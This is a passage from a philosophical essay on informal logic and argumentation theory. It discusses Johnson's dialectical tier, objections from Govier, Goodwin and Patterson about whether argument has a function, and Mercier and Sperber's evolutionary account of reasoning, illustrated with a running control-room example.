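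Trudy Govier doubted that consequences needed a separate criterion, since a critic who noticed an awkward consequence would raise it as an objection. Johnson agreed, and in 2002 he proposed different criteria, under which the arguer should deal with the appropriate objections, state them accurately and answer them adequately. If the operator talked about the age of the gauge and never mentioned the lamp, he would be ignoring the most pressing objection. If he replied as though the doubter had said that lamps never fail, he would be misrepresenting her. If he said only "lamps do that sometimes", his answer would be inadequate. Johnson suggested judging answers mostly by the criteria for the core, because an answer is usually an argument too. He called the question of which objections are appropriate "uncharted territory" and did not suggest how to decide it.

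His own example is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they are infallible. He then imagines the objection that a government which forbids the spread of error assumes no more infallibility than when it does anything else on its own judgement. He develops this objection at length, without attributing it to any particular opponent, before replying that the government assumes "very much more".

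### The regress objection

The book contains the sentence "an argument without a dialectical tier is not an argument". Taken literally, this means that the operator hadn't given an argument until he dealt with the lamp and the gauge, and that most everyday one-line arguments aren't arguments. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Half of them couldn't state an objection to their own view. They could still give reasons for it, and it seems more helpful to tell them that their arguments are one-sided than that they haven't given any.

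Johnson meant to set a demanding standard. In *Commentary on Govier*, Johnson (1997) calls the usual notion of argument "too loose, too permissive" and says that an argument with no replies to objections is incomplete, like a two-storey house without its second storey. This analogy is milder than what the book says, because a house missing one storey is still at least partly a house.

Govier, who thought the basic proposal a good one, also saw that it seems to start a regress. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, sets out her reasoning in steps:

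1. Every argument must have a dialectical tier.
2. Dialectical tiers are arguments, or contain arguments.
3. So every dialectical tier must have a dialectical tier.
4. So every argument has an infinite number of them.

The operator in the control room argues that the lamp shows only power, so it doesn't show that the pump is running. Someone could object that he has misread the wiring diagram. His answer would be another argument, and he would have to answer objections to that one too. Govier called this regress "a staircase that mounts forever". Nobody can have a duty to give infinitely many arguments for one conclusion.

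In 2002 Johnson replied that he had never meant to require a dialectical tier of every argument, and he apologised for the confusion. He said that only the *paradigm case* has one, meaning the fully developed kind of argument that he thinks a theory should mainly be about, such as Mill's argument or the one in Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail". He had used the same phrase in his 1997 answer to Govier. It also appears in the book, two pages before the sentence that contradicts this restriction.

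Under the revision, one-line arguments count as arguments again. The revision also blocks step 1, so the regress no longer starts automatically. Mill's essay needs a dialectical tier, but his individual replies can be ordinary arguments without one. Hans Hansen pointed out that a difficulty remains for the arguments that do need a tier. If a reader has a serious objection to one of Mill's replies, she is no more persuaded than before, and the revision doesn't specify when Mill may stop answering objections.

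Johnson also compared answering objections to supporting premises. A premise may need support from further premises, which may need support themselves, yet nobody concludes that every argument is infinitely long. Whatever stops the regress of premises should also stop the regress of objections. This seems to be his best reply. Support for a premise can usually stop when it reaches something the audience accepts, so answers to objections could stop when the audience has no more objections. Govier similarly suggested that an arguer need only answer the objections her audience takes seriously.

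Johnson doesn't want the audience to decide where the answers may stop. Members of an audience disagree with each other. Johnson, for example, might take an objection seriously while Blair does not and their colleague Robert Pinto is undecided. There may also be a good objection that nobody in the audience has heard of, as in the case of the journal editor. But then something other than the audience has to decide, and Johnson had not worked out an alternative.

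Aikin defends the stricter requirement using what epistemologists call *defeaters*. A defeater is new information that leaves a person no longer justified in believing something on the evidence she had. It can *undercut* her reason without showing that the belief is false, as "the gauge is old" does, or *rebut* the belief itself, as "I can hear the pump running" does. A reply can restore the original reason, for example with a record of a recent gauge test, or supply a new one, such as a photograph of the motionless shaft.

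According to Aikin, a hearer with an unanswered objection isn't rational in accepting the conclusion, even if her objection is mistaken. This is his answer to Jonathan Adler, who says that an arguer may dismiss an objection without explanation if he has good reason to think it fails. The evidence may support the operator's conclusion even if the argument never mentions the lamp, but the argument still gives the doubter no reason that she can recognise as good enough. Aikin thinks the usual answers to the regress of justification are available for this regress too. Perhaps some reasons need no further argument, or an arguer can answer a challenge by appealing to the coherence of a whole system of beliefs. Or perhaps every argument is unfinished, and people stop because they are "tired, bored, or hungry".

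Aikin makes a good case that the operator can't rationally persuade the doubter without answering her. But this is a condition for persuading her, and it doesn't follow that he had given no argument before he answered.

Hansen (2002), in *An Exploration of Johnson's Sense of ‘Argument’*, calls Johnson's concept a hybrid of the two ordinary senses of the word: reasons for a conclusion and an expressed disagreement. That may be why it is so hard to say where an argument in Johnson's sense ends, since a disagreement, unlike a set of reasons, can go on for as long as either side has something to say.

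### Persuasion, resolution and justification

Functional definitions need not all name the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic describes three old approaches to argument. Rhetoric treats it as an attempt to persuade an audience, dialectic as a move in an exchange between people with opposing views, and logic as an attempt to justify a conclusion. (Jean Goodwin denies that arguments have a function at all, and Blair offers counterexamples to persuasion in particular.)

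If the function of argument is to persuade, it matters a good deal whether the persuasion has to be rational. Johnson says that rhetoric is concerned with effective persuasion and informal logic with rational persuasion, and that both are worth studying. If the journal editor aims only at effective persuasion, he doesn't need to mention the objection his audience hasn't heard. An arguer with this aim answers an objection only when he would lose some of his audience by leaving it unanswered.

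Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the Amsterdam school known as *pragma-dialectics*, hold that the function of argumentation is to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. They describe an ideal procedure, the critical discussion, in four stages. The parties first establish that they disagree, then agree on rules and on what they can take for granted. Next, one of them defends a standpoint while the other questions it. Finally, they decide whether the defence has held up. If it has, the doubter withdraws her doubt; otherwise the defender withdraws the standpoint. The rules forbid, for instance, silencing the other side or presenting a premise as agreed when it isn't.

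The objections in a critical discussion are those of the opponent. Agnes van Rees, who reviewed Johnson's book from this point of view, wrote that an arguer needs to answer only the actual or anticipated objections of the person he is trying to convince. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson replied that this works in face-to-face discussion but is less helpful to someone writing for readers who can't answer back. His reply is weaker than it looks, because van Rees had included anticipated objections, and writers do anticipate objections. The two differ over objections that no reader would raise, which only Johnson requires an arguer to answer.

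Hitchcock moved Johnson's theory some way towards this view. In *The Practice of Argumentative Discussion* (2002), he kept persuasion as the arguer's aim but made the goal of the whole discussion a shared, rationally supported position on the issue. Johnson accepted this new goal, which allows for the arguer to be the one who changes his mind.

Douglas Walton, partly in work with Erik Krabbe, held that people argue in several kinds of dialogue with different goals. In a persuasion dialogue, the parties start from a conflict of opinion, and each tries to persuade the other using premises the other accepts. In an inquiry, they try to prove or disprove something. In a negotiation, they try to settle a conflict of interests, and in a deliberation, they try to decide what to do. The other main types are information-seeking dialogues and quarrels. Whether a move is acceptable depends on the type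 of dialogue. A union's threat to strike is a normal part of a wage negotiation, but it doesn't help establish whether the company can afford the rise.

On the epistemic account, an argument's function is to improve what people are justified in believing. John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that an argument should take someone from what she already knows or justifiably believes to something she wasn't yet justified in believing. Christoph Lumer similarly holds that an argument should guide its addressee to recognise for herself that the thesis is true, or at least acceptable. On this account, an argument can persuade everyone and settle the dispute but still fail, because the reason that persuaded them may be a bad one.

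### When the audience accepts a false premise

Informal logicians have long disagreed about whether premises must be true or only accepted. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) proposed replacing truth with acceptance, partly because, to an onlooker, a speaker who calls a premise true is only reporting that he accepts it. Johnson and Blair's 1977 textbook also required acceptability but not truth, and Johnson later considered it a mistake to have left truth out. One of his reasons is that other terms of assessment, such as "valid" and "consistent", already involve truth. He also thinks it would be strange if people could say "that's just not true" of a statement anywhere except in an argument.

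Govier observes that a premise can meet either of the two requirements without meeting the other. It may fit everything that people know and everything the experts say, and still be false. An audience may also reject a true premise, as in the McMaster notes' example of a medieval audience hearing that the sun does not revolve around the earth.

Suppose again that the gauge is faulty. It shows 93, but the pump is at 70, and the false reading has tripped the cut-out, so the pump is off after all. The operator and the doubter both trust the gauge. The operator gives his argument, answers the doubter's questions about the lamp, and convinces her.

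If an argument's function is to persuade effectively, this one has succeeded completely. By Johnson's criteria it isn't a good argument, because one premise is false, even though the operator did nothing wrong and the conclusion happens to be true.

A pragma-dialectician would say the operator and the doubter have resolved their difference, because both accepted the gauge reading as a starting point and neither broke a rule. If one of them had questioned the reading, they would have needed to agree on a way to check it, such as a second thermometer.

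On Walton's account, the verdict depends on the type of dialogue. Since the doubter accepted the temperature premise, the operator was entitled to use it to persuade her. If the plant held an inquiry into whether the pump had been off at noon, the investigators would have to establish the temperature before relying on it, and one unchecked reading wouldn't be enough.

The epistemic verdict depends on their evidence about the gauge. If a technician tested it last month and nothing has seemed wrong since, the doubter is justified in believing that the pump is off, and the argument has improved her position despite its false premise. If instead a label on the gauge says that it was last tested eleven years ago, and both of them have ignored it, she isn't justified, even though they agree. Biro and Siegel use this kind of case against pragma-dialectics: two people can start from a premise that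 neither was justified in accepting, follow all the rules of discussion, and end with an unjustified belief. Pragma-dialecticians, who follow Karl Popper in denying that any belief is ever finally justified, reply that anyone can reopen the question and challenge the premise.

This reply would help if somebody did reopen it. Until then, Biro and Siegel are right that the account treats the tested gauge and the neglected one alike, as long as both parties accept the reading. Johnson's truth criterion doesn't distinguish them either, because the premise is false in both cases. The difference between the tested and neglected gauges matters for deciding whether the doubter was careless. Someone about to put a hand into the pump's machinery will care more about whether the premises are true. So both standards seem useful, and trouble comes mainly from using the single word "good" to report both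 results. Johnson calls the task of fitting truth and acceptability into one theory the Integration Problem. In 1997 he said he believed he had a solution but no time to present it.

The accounts also differ when the premise is true but the audience rejects it. Suppose the gauge works and the pump did pass 90, but the doubter distrusts all gauges for no good reason. The argument doesn't persuade her or resolve the disagreement. By Johnson's criteria, the operator has to support the premise further because the doubter won't accept it. Govier remarks that a logician can pound the table and insist that people ought to be persuaded because his argument is sound, but he will have to say more if he wants to persuade them. On the epistemic account, the operator may already have given the doubter a good reason, which she is unreasonably ignoring.

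In another version of the case, the gauge is again faulty and had passed its last test, but the operator has just learned that it is broken and the doubter has not. He uses the premise anyway because he knows she will accept it, and the argument persuades her as effectively as before. The argument fails Johnson's criteria both because the premise is false and because the operator withholds an objection he knows about. An epistemic account has to specify whose justification counts, because the doubter has the same evidence, and so the same justification, as when the operator was honest, while he no longer has any reason to believe the premise.

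## Objections to putting persuasion into the definition

If an argument is by definition an attempt at rational persuasion, then a single clear case of someone giving an argument without trying to persuade anyone would refute the definition. In *Argument and Its Uses*, Blair lists seven uses of argument that he thinks are different from persuasion. He complains that his colleagues focus on persuasion so much that they build it into their definitions. Michael Scriven did so openly in a 1976 book, where he gave persuasion as the function of an argument. Blair finds the same assumption in milder definitions, including an early one of Hitchcock's, that call an argument a set of "claims", because he thinks that word already implies persuasion. Bassham doubts that it does, but he agrees that people can argue without trying to persuade, and he examines which of the seven uses prove it.

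### Uses other than persuasion

Blair's "quasi-persuasion" means strengthening or weakening a belief that someone already holds, or opening her mind to a possibility. Suppose the doubter in the control room already thinks that the pump is probably off, and the operator mentions the temperature to make her surer. Bassham says that this is simply persuasion, since the operator wants her to accept the conclusion with, say, 90% certainty instead of 60%. He says much the same about convincing a sceptic that something is possible. His reply works when the operator wants to make her surer, but it works less well if the operator argues outright that the pump is off and hopes only that she will stop ruling it out. The operator is then trying to persuade her of something other than the conclusion of his argument.

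People also use arguments for inquiry, when they weigh the reasons on all sides to decide what to believe or do. Teachers use them for instruction, because students understand a theory better once they know what convinced its supporters and what its critics said, and for evaluation, because teachers can judge from a student's essay how much the student has understood. Bassham thinks these three examples rely on an ambiguity in the word "use". Anyone can use an argument as a translation exercise or to stall for time without asserting it, so he thinks the relevant question is whether someone can *offer* an argument with no intention of persuading.

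That deals with the teacher who assigns the essay, but not with the student who writes it, who does offer arguments and may only want a good mark. Inquiry also seems a better counterexample than Bassham allows. An engineer who wonders whether the pump is off, and asks herself what the temperature gives her reason to believe, is treating the temperature as a reason, not as an exercise. She need not be trying to persuade herself, because, as Blair points out, an inquirer may start without any position to persuade herself of. Bassham excludes her only by assuming that an argument has to be offered to count as used.

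In what Blair calls collaboration, two people who disagree look for what is right in each other's views and build on it, instead of trying to win. Bassham objects that this describes the activity of argumentation, which everyone agrees can have goals other than persuasion. He seems right. Even if the operator and the doubter pool what they know about the pump, each reason one of them gives may still be an attempt to convince the other. Blair himself wonders whether collaboration is just a kind of inquiry.

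Bassham accepts the remaining two uses, rationale-giving and justification, of which rationale-giving is the clearer case. A judge, or a panel that awards research grants, often has to give reasons for a decision, however it was reached. The reasons are meant to show that the decision can be supported under the official criteria, and the panel hasn't failed if the losing applicants remain unconvinced. Blair describes justification as trying to win others over by showing them the considerations one finds compelling oneself, and he admits that this may just be persuasion. Bassham describes it as defending a belief without intending to persuade anybody, and only his version is a counterexample to putting persuasion into the definition.

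### Arguers who don't expect to convince anyone

Bassham adds three cases of his own. A defence lawyer argues for a client who is obviously guilty. The lawyer knows the jury won't believe him and probably hopes it won't, but he still offers reasons for a conclusion. A preacher tells his congregation to love one another and quotes scripture in support, although none of them doubts it. He wants to remind them of it and move them to act on it. College debaters defend a conclusion they may not believe, because they want to win. They do try to persuade the judges that they have argued better than the other side, but that isn't the conclusion they are defending.

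The preacher is the weakest of these cases, because persuasion can aim at action as well as belief, and he may be trying to persuade his listeners to act. The lawyer and the debaters are stronger cases. Jurors can assess the lawyer's argument just as they would a sincere one, and if he came to believe in his client halfway through the speech, nobody would say that he had only then begun to give an argument. This counts against the possible reply that he and the debaters are only playing the part of persuaders.

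In 2001 Robert Pinto wrote that the word "argument" applies to a sequence of propositions only when they serve as "instruments of persuasion", a line that *Argument and Its Uses* quotes as typical of the field. By 2010 he had changed his mind and was arguing against the view that arguments are by definition attempts to persuade. He now held that an arguer need only intend to make it apparent to an audience that there is a reason for something. If she wants a further effect, it need not be the one her reasons support. Pinto called the effect *direct* when hearers come to believe or do what the reasons are reasons for, and *oblique* when something else happens. Suppose an engineer argues at a meeting that the pump needs replacing. Her colleagues aren't persuaded, but they can't find a flaw in the argument, so they keep quiet and the proposal passes. If she hoped for that, her argument had its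 intended effect without persuading anyone of its conclusion.

In his later view, Pinto still gives every arguer the minimal aim of making a reason apparent. Structural definitions already require nearly the same thing, so his change of view brings him close to a structural definition.

Hitchcock thinks that arguments as a class have no common function. There are arguments that nobody has ever thought of, and nobody uses those to persuade, justify or establish anything. He thinks textbooks that define argument as rational persuasion mistake one use of arguments for the concept. Lack of use isn't enough to show that something has no function, since a fire extinguisher that nobody ever uses is still for putting out fires. But somebody made the extinguisher for that purpose, whereas an argument that nobody has thought of has no maker. Hitchcock's point therefore holds for arguments as abstract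 structures, but the arguments people actually give may still have a common purpose.

A defender of the functional definition could also accept that individual arguers, such as the lawyer, the debaters and the silenced colleagues, can want things other than persuasion. The defender could still say that persuasion is the purpose of the *practice* of arguing. On this view, the lawyer takes part in a practice whose purpose he does not share. To answer this version, a critic has to examine whether the practice has a purpose.

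### The missing evidence for a function

Goodwin (2007), in *Argument Has No Function*, does so. She doesn't deny that arguments are useful or that people give them for purposes. She objects to a way of building theories, which makes three assertions:

- An argument takes place within a joint activity, meaning one whose participants recognise that their efforts serve something they share. (A tango is a joint activity, and a war isn't.)
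- The joint activity has the function of achieving some social good.
- The norms of argument include the rules that arguers must follow for the activity to achieve that good.

She finds all three in Johnson's theory and in pragma-dialectics, but her main example is Walton. On his account, the operator and the doubter are in a dialogue with a collective goal, such as resolving an issue. The burden of proof sets how much evidence is enough, because otherwise the dialogue might never end. The operator owes the doubter that much evidence because the dialogue depends on it. Walton finds a social good even in a quarrel, which can bring hidden grievances into the open so that the two people can make up.

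Goodwin doubts whether these joint activities exist, but she sets that doubt aside and asks how anyone knows what they achieve. She takes her definition of function from the sociologist Robert Merton, who said that an institution's functions are its observed consequences that help a society adapt. So to show that arguing has the function of resolving disagreements, someone would have to observe it regularly resolving them. Goodwin would accept a significant case, or statistics showing that mutual understanding increases in a society when people argue more. Theorists offer neither, and usually announce the function at the start as though it were obvious. In the 1950s and 1960s, sociologists had faced the same complaint about their own functional theories.

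The lack of evidence matters more because two studies cited by Goodwin suggest that arguing does other things. In 1984 Deborah Schiffrin described Jewish speakers who argued for the sake of it and to maintain their relationships. Gary Fine's 2001 study of American high school debaters suggested that debating lets bright adolescents test the limits of acceptable behaviour, for example by making outrageous arguments that are still valid under the local rules. Most people would also say from everyday experience that arguing mainly makes the participants angry.

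Goodwin also speculates that rich and powerful people might promote argument as a way to settle disputes because they expect to win, since they have more of the education, information and confidence that arguing well requires. They might also encourage everyone to believe that argument benefits all, so that the losers blame themselves. In American college debates, whoever proposes a change has to make the initial case for it, and Tom Goodnight saw a conservative political philosophy in this rule. If Goodwin's speculation were true, arguing would have important and lasting consequences, but they would benefit one group at the expense of another and wouldn't be a social good.

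According to *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation* (2010), Marc Angenot concluded that theorists should separate argumentation from persuasion because arguing so rarely persuades. His premise may be true, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, since people can do something for a purpose they rarely achieve. Most job applications fail, and people still write them to get jobs. Rarity matters more on Merton's definition, because an effect that seldom occurs can hardly be a regular consequence of arguing.

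One reply Goodwin considers is that arguing has a hidden function that angry participants don't notice. She has heard pragma-dialecticians say that hostile arguers produce better arguments because they want so badly to win. She answers that a hidden function needs more evidence than an obvious one. Another reply is that the theorists are describing an ideal, not a fact. Govier, for example, said the claim that rational persuasion is the function of argument was not "straightforwardly empirical". Goodwin answers that an ideal also needs a defence. A theorist could show that treating a real debate as a critical discussion leads to better criticism than an intelligent amateur could manage, or that arguers in practice already hold one another to the rules of the ideal.

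She also proposes a test. If the point of arguing were to resolve a dispute, it should sound paradoxical to say, "I am making an argument, but I'm not trying to resolve our dispute." She thinks it sounds fine, and offers her own paper as an example, since she doesn't expect to change the mind of anyone committed to a function claim. But she also says she wants to make these theorists think, and hopes that thinking will lead them to the correct answer. That is at least an indirect hope of persuading them, so the lawyer with the guilty client would have been a better example.

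Walton has a partial defence, because he recognises several types of dialogue and could add sociability or class struggle to the list. Goodwin replies that Walton then has to say which type a given conversation belongs to, since the norms depend on it. Walton himself says that a debate in a legislature is typically a mixture of all six of his main types. The participants may also disagree about which type they are in, for example when each side in a public controversy says the burden of proof lies with the other. To settle that, they would need another dialogue, and they might also disagree about its type.

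### Why a function would not fix the norms

Goodwin argues that even if someone found evidence that arguing reliably produces mutual understanding, we couldn't infer how individual arguers ought to behave. She draws a comparison with the theory that markets turn individual greed into general wealth. If that theory is right, a government may be wise to use greed, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to be greedy. Likewise, a function of arguing might give the designers of a parliament a reason to encourage arguing. It is less clear why that function should oblige a speaker to answer an objection, particularly if she has never heard of it.

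Goodwin's other objection is that different sets of rules could serve the same function. Every society has to raise its children, but parents, trained specialists or the elders of the group could do it. Similarly, someone has to support a new argument and defend it against objections. The usual rule gives this work to whoever put the argument forward, but Goodwin suggests, not very seriously, that a society could give it to professionals in "National Argument Clinics" or to senior members of the faction that the argument helps. Rules can also differ over which objections need an answer and how thorough the answer must be. Nobody has shown that any one of these arrangements is necessary for mutual understanding, or even that it works best.

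This is a serious problem for theories that try to derive detailed duties from a general aim. Johnson's journal editor, for instance, is supposed to answer an objection that his audience has never heard. Perhaps audiences would understand a subject better if all speakers did this, but they might understand it equally well if each speaker gave one side and the organisers always invited an opponent.

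### Obligations that arguers take on

If an arguer's obligations don't come from a function, they need another source, and Goodwin thinks that people create them while they talk. She was inspired by the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied telephone calls to a suicide prevention service. The staff had trouble getting callers to give their names. In one call the staff member gave his own name first, which would normally lead the caller to do the same. The caller said that he couldn't hear. The staff member repeated his name, the caller repeated it back, and the moment for the caller to give his own name had passed. Sacks wondered whether saying that he couldn't hear was a methodical way to avoid an obligation. Goodwin suggests that arguers may similarly avoid obligations, impose them on others and take them on themselves.

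Arguers take on a burden of proof because it is hard to make people respond. Suppose the doubter is busy and inclined to ignore the operator. If he says, "I can prove that the pump is off, and I'll answer anything you ask," his offer obliges her to listen, since she would look unreasonable if she turned it down. The same offer obliges him to argue well, since he now has to prove his claim and reply if she asks about the green lamp. If he had only remarked in passing that the pump was probably off, he would owe her much less, and she would have less reason to pay attention.

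Goodwin accepts that some institutions, such as trials and academic conferences, have their own rules, but says that people have to work to get others into them and keep them there. Even child custody mediation, which is supposed to be a model of rational dispute resolution, requires a court order, threatened penalties and a third person who constantly steers the parties back to the rules. American presidential candidates commonly negotiate for weeks and produce hundreds of pages of rules before debating.

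Goodwin's account explains why arguers' obligations vary so much between conversations, and why what people said earlier affects who has to prove what. It is less able to explain the obligations of arguers who carefully avoid promising anything. If Johnson's editor tells his audience that he will give only his own side, he has arguably taken on no duty to mention the new objection, but Johnson would still say that he had one. Goodwin could reply that a scholar who presents a position in public vouches for it, whatever disclaimers he adds. But then the obligation comes partly from what audiences generally expect of scholars, and nothing the editor said created that expectation.

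### Patterson's defence of a function

Patterson (2011), in *Functionalism, Normativity and the Concept of Argumentation*, calls Goodwin's attack "powerful and convincing" but thinks functionalism can survive it. He concedes that its theories need more empirical support, but says they are mainly philosophical proposals about how people ought to argue and can have value in other ways. Walton's models, for example, have been useful in computer science and legal studies.

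Patterson responds to the evidence that arguing has many effects by separating an arguer's motive, the effect of her argument on some occasion, and the function of arguing. He describes a man repairing his car who uses a wrench to hammer a bent piece of metal back into place. The man may have picked up the wrench because it was heavy, because he thought it lucky, or because he was too lazy to fetch his hammer. The effect may be that the metal goes back into place. The function of wrenches is still to tighten and loosen fasteners, and Patterson would say so even if many people regularly used them as hammers. By the same reasoning, debaters who argue to win and friends who argue for company don't show that arguing has no function of its own.

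He also thinks that a function can support criticism. If the man mangles the metal, we can tell him he should have used a hammer. Similarly, if a patient with a life-threatening illness held a poetry slam to decide whether to try an experimental treatment, we could criticise her for not talking over the reasons with her doctor and family, because argumentation is the right tool for such a decision.

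Patterson's example of the patient doesn't quite answer Goodwin's objection. Goodwin asked why the function of arguing should require one set of rules for arguers and not another, but the example compares arguing with a different activity. People can agree that the patient should discuss her treatment instead of holding a poetry slam, and still disagree about whether her doctor has to raise objections she hasn't thought of. Patterson doesn't list the rules of argumentation, and he expects them to change as the practice changes, so Goodwin's objection largely stands. In response to the objection about moving from facts to obligations, he rejects the distinction between facts and values on which he thinks it rests, and refers readers to other philosophers for the reasons.

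Patterson proposes that the function of argumentation is *rational doxastic coordination*. "Doxastic" means relating to belief, and doxastic coordination is bringing several people's beliefs into harmony by any means. Argumentation, Patterson says, does this rationally. A community can also coordinate beliefs by sharing a myth, by reciting a creed, or by force, if those in charge punish or kill people who disagree. None of these other methods depends on whether the resulting beliefs are true.

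Patterson explains this by comparing beliefs to maps of one territory, drawn by people standing in different places. One person's map has a tree on it and another's doesn't. They compare notes and work out that a rock is blocking the second person's view. Their maps now differ less, or at least the two people understand why the maps differ. The combined map, which shows both the tree and the rock, also fits the territory better. Patterson thinks the functions other theorists propose, such as resolving differences and justifying beliefs, all contribute to this kind of coordination.

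In his view, coordination doesn't require agreement on the conclusion. Argumentation has succeeded if the operator and the doubter each come to understand why the other thinks as they do, even if they don't settle whether the pump is off. This makes the proposal more plausible, since people often come away from an argument unconvinced but better informed. It also makes the proposal hard to test, because almost any conversation brings two people's beliefs closer on some point, and even a furious quarrel can leave both people with a very clear idea of what the other thinks.

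If an argument can fully serve its function without persuading anyone of its conclusion, then its function isn't persuasion. So Patterson may have defended functionalism against Goodwin, but he hasn't defended the functional definition as the encyclopedia states it. He is also writing about the activity of argumentation. Goodwin similarly says that arguments can at best *contribute* to an activity with a function, along with a lot of other talk. Trials consist largely of sentences, but the purpose of a trial doesn't determine what a sentence is. Likewise, the purpose of argumentation need not determine what an argument is.

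At the end of his paper, Patterson says that he has outlined his account but not yet argued for it, and that Goodwin's demand that functionalists show how they know argumentation does what they say remains unanswered. Goodwin's title also claims more than she proves. She shows that nobody has demonstrated a function and that a function wouldn't settle the norms, but arguing could still have a function that nobody has demonstrated. Patterson does establish that the variety of uses doesn't rule out a function. The wrench example shows no more than that, because we know what wrenches are for from the people who design and sell them, and nobody designed argumentation.

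### Functions without a designer

Biologists have a way to assign functions to things that nobody designed. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. The pumping explains why animals have hearts, because animals whose hearts pumped well survived to pass them on. The sound doesn't explain this, though it is useful to doctors. On this account, a thing's function is the effect it was selected for, meaning the effect that explains why things of its kind arose and persisted.

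A selected function depends on history, whereas Merton's definition is based on useful consequences that we can observe now. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, even if it fails to pump. Useful effects that played no part in the selection don't count as functions.

Patterson appeals to an account of this sort when he says that argumentation evolved to coordinate our beliefs. He compares it with eyesight. Larry sees a finch on his railing and believes that one is there. His perception is working properly only if, in ordinary conditions, he wouldn't have believed this had there been no finch. Without his glasses, he might be wrong about the bird. One such mistake doesn't count against the claim that perception is for representing what is there, but systematic mistakes would. Likewise, arguing might often fail to coordinate beliefs and still have that function.

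Patterson observes that argumentation exists in very different cultures, with indigenous traditions in India and China among others. It has lasted there alongside storytelling and rule by elders, either of which might have replaced it. He infers that it gives people something valuable that the alternatives don't, or don't give as well. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the valuable thing. Goodwin's story about power would also explain why argumentation has lasted, if the people who benefited from it were able to keep it going. Because more than one effect could explain its persistence, we need to find features of the practice, or of the minds that engage in it, that fit one explanation better than the others.

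### Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber look for such features in the human mind. They use "function" in the biological sense and ask why people evolved the ability to reason. By reasoning they mean something narrower than thinking. People draw most of their conclusions intuitively, without being aware of the process, but when they reason, they are aware of both a conclusion and an argument that justifies accepting it.

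Mercier and Sperber think the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. Philosophers since ancient Greece, and most psychologists who discuss the question, have supposed instead that it exists to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber start by noting that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that some of those others are dishonest. Listeners protect themselves partly by judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and partly by checking whether the claim fits what they already believe. These checks keep out lies, but they can also keep out true and useful information when it is surprising or comes from a stranger.

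A speaker who can't rely on trust can offer premises that the listener already accepts, and show her that it would be less coherent to accept them and reject his conclusion. She can then evaluate his argument without trusting him about the conclusion. Both of them benefit, because more true information gets through and she still has some protection against lies. According to Mercier and Sperber, this benefit gave people who could produce and judge arguments an advantage, and the ability spread.

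They allow that reasoning may have other functions. Human feet let us both walk and run, but their shape suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function. In the same way, the details of how people reason should show what reasoning is mainly for. People look mostly for reasons that support what they already think, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. This would be strange if reasoning were for improving one's own beliefs, but it makes good sense in someone preparing to convince others. The theory also predicts that people will reason poorly about abstract problems when alone, and better when they have someone to argue with.

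The best-known evidence for this last prediction comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. A common version uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Many choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule doesn't say that *only* vowels go with even numbers.

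Sperber (2009), in *Reasoning as a social competence*, reports an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which only 9% of participants working alone solved the problem, compared with 70% of groups of five or six. When members tried the problem individually before discussing it, 80% of the groups succeeded, including 30% of the groups in which nobody had solved it alone.

The groups that went straight into discussion solved the problem much more often than they would have if success depended on including someone who could solve it alone. If 9% of people can do that, chance would put at least one of them in about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six. So discussion seems to help people find the answer as well as spread it, as one would expect if people are good at spotting flaws in each other's reasons.

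The result fits the theory but doesn't prove much about evolution. The selection task has one right answer, and a person who sees it can show the others why it is right. Many of the questions people argue about aren't like this. Times Higher Education's review of *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber's later book, treats the group results as important evidence but adds that group deliberation doesn't always succeed. Groups also do better than individuals at many things that rely on abilities that didn't evolve for group use. Two people will usually find a lost key sooner than one, for example, though eyes didn't evolve for searching in pairs. The combination of a biased search for arguments and good judgement of other people's arguments is stronger evidence than the group scores alone, because the traditional view has no obvious explanation for the bias.

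A critic, Prochownik, points out that giving reasons in public has other social effects. For example, members of an established group can shape its identity by sharing their reasons. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply to a related suggestion, that people use reasons to signal their allegiances. They argue that because people can also signal allegiances by wearing a religious or political sign, such signaling may not have directly influenced the evolution of reason. In that case it would not be part of reason's function, even when it is someone's main goal in offering reasons. Patterson's wrench example draws the same distinction between motive and function. But the reply depends on evidence about which effects mattered in the past, and people can change each other's minds without arguments too, for example by showing that they are trustworthy.

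### Why the function of reasoning leaves the definition open

Even if Mercier and Sperber are right, their theory doesn't supply the functional definition. It explains the function of reasoning, not the function of the arguments people produce by reasoning. They also describe arguments in largely structural terms. In *Why do humans reason?*, an argument is a complex representation that includes premises, a conclusion and at least some indication of how the premises support it, with no mention of persuasion. So one could accept their whole evolutionary theory and still use Blair's or Hitchcock's definition of argument.

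Someone might answer that we classify many biological things by function. We call a diseased heart a heart because of what hearts are for, even if it can't pump. Perhaps an argument is likewise anything people produce by using an ability that evolved for persuasion, whether or not they are trying to persuade anyone. Under that definition, the engineer with the private notebook gives an argument, and so does the lawyer who hopes to lose. But the definition then no longer excludes the cases that made it different from a structural one.

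The selected function also fits badly with *rational* persuasion. Mercier and Sperber say that skilled arguers are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". If the norms of argument came from what reasoning evolved for, a speaker who ignored the evidence against him and convinced everyone might be arguing as he should. Johnson would call him a bad arguer, and most people would agree. Listeners can reject weak arguments, which limits such a speaker's success, but a speaker who does fool them still hasn't met the standards of good argument.

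If the traditional view were correct, and reasoning had evolved to help individuals plan and correct their own mistakes, psychologists would need another explanation for confirmation bias, but the operator would still have given the doubter an argument. We can tell that he did from the reason he offered, the claim he offered it for, and her doubt about whether the pump was off.

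## Telling an argument from an explanation

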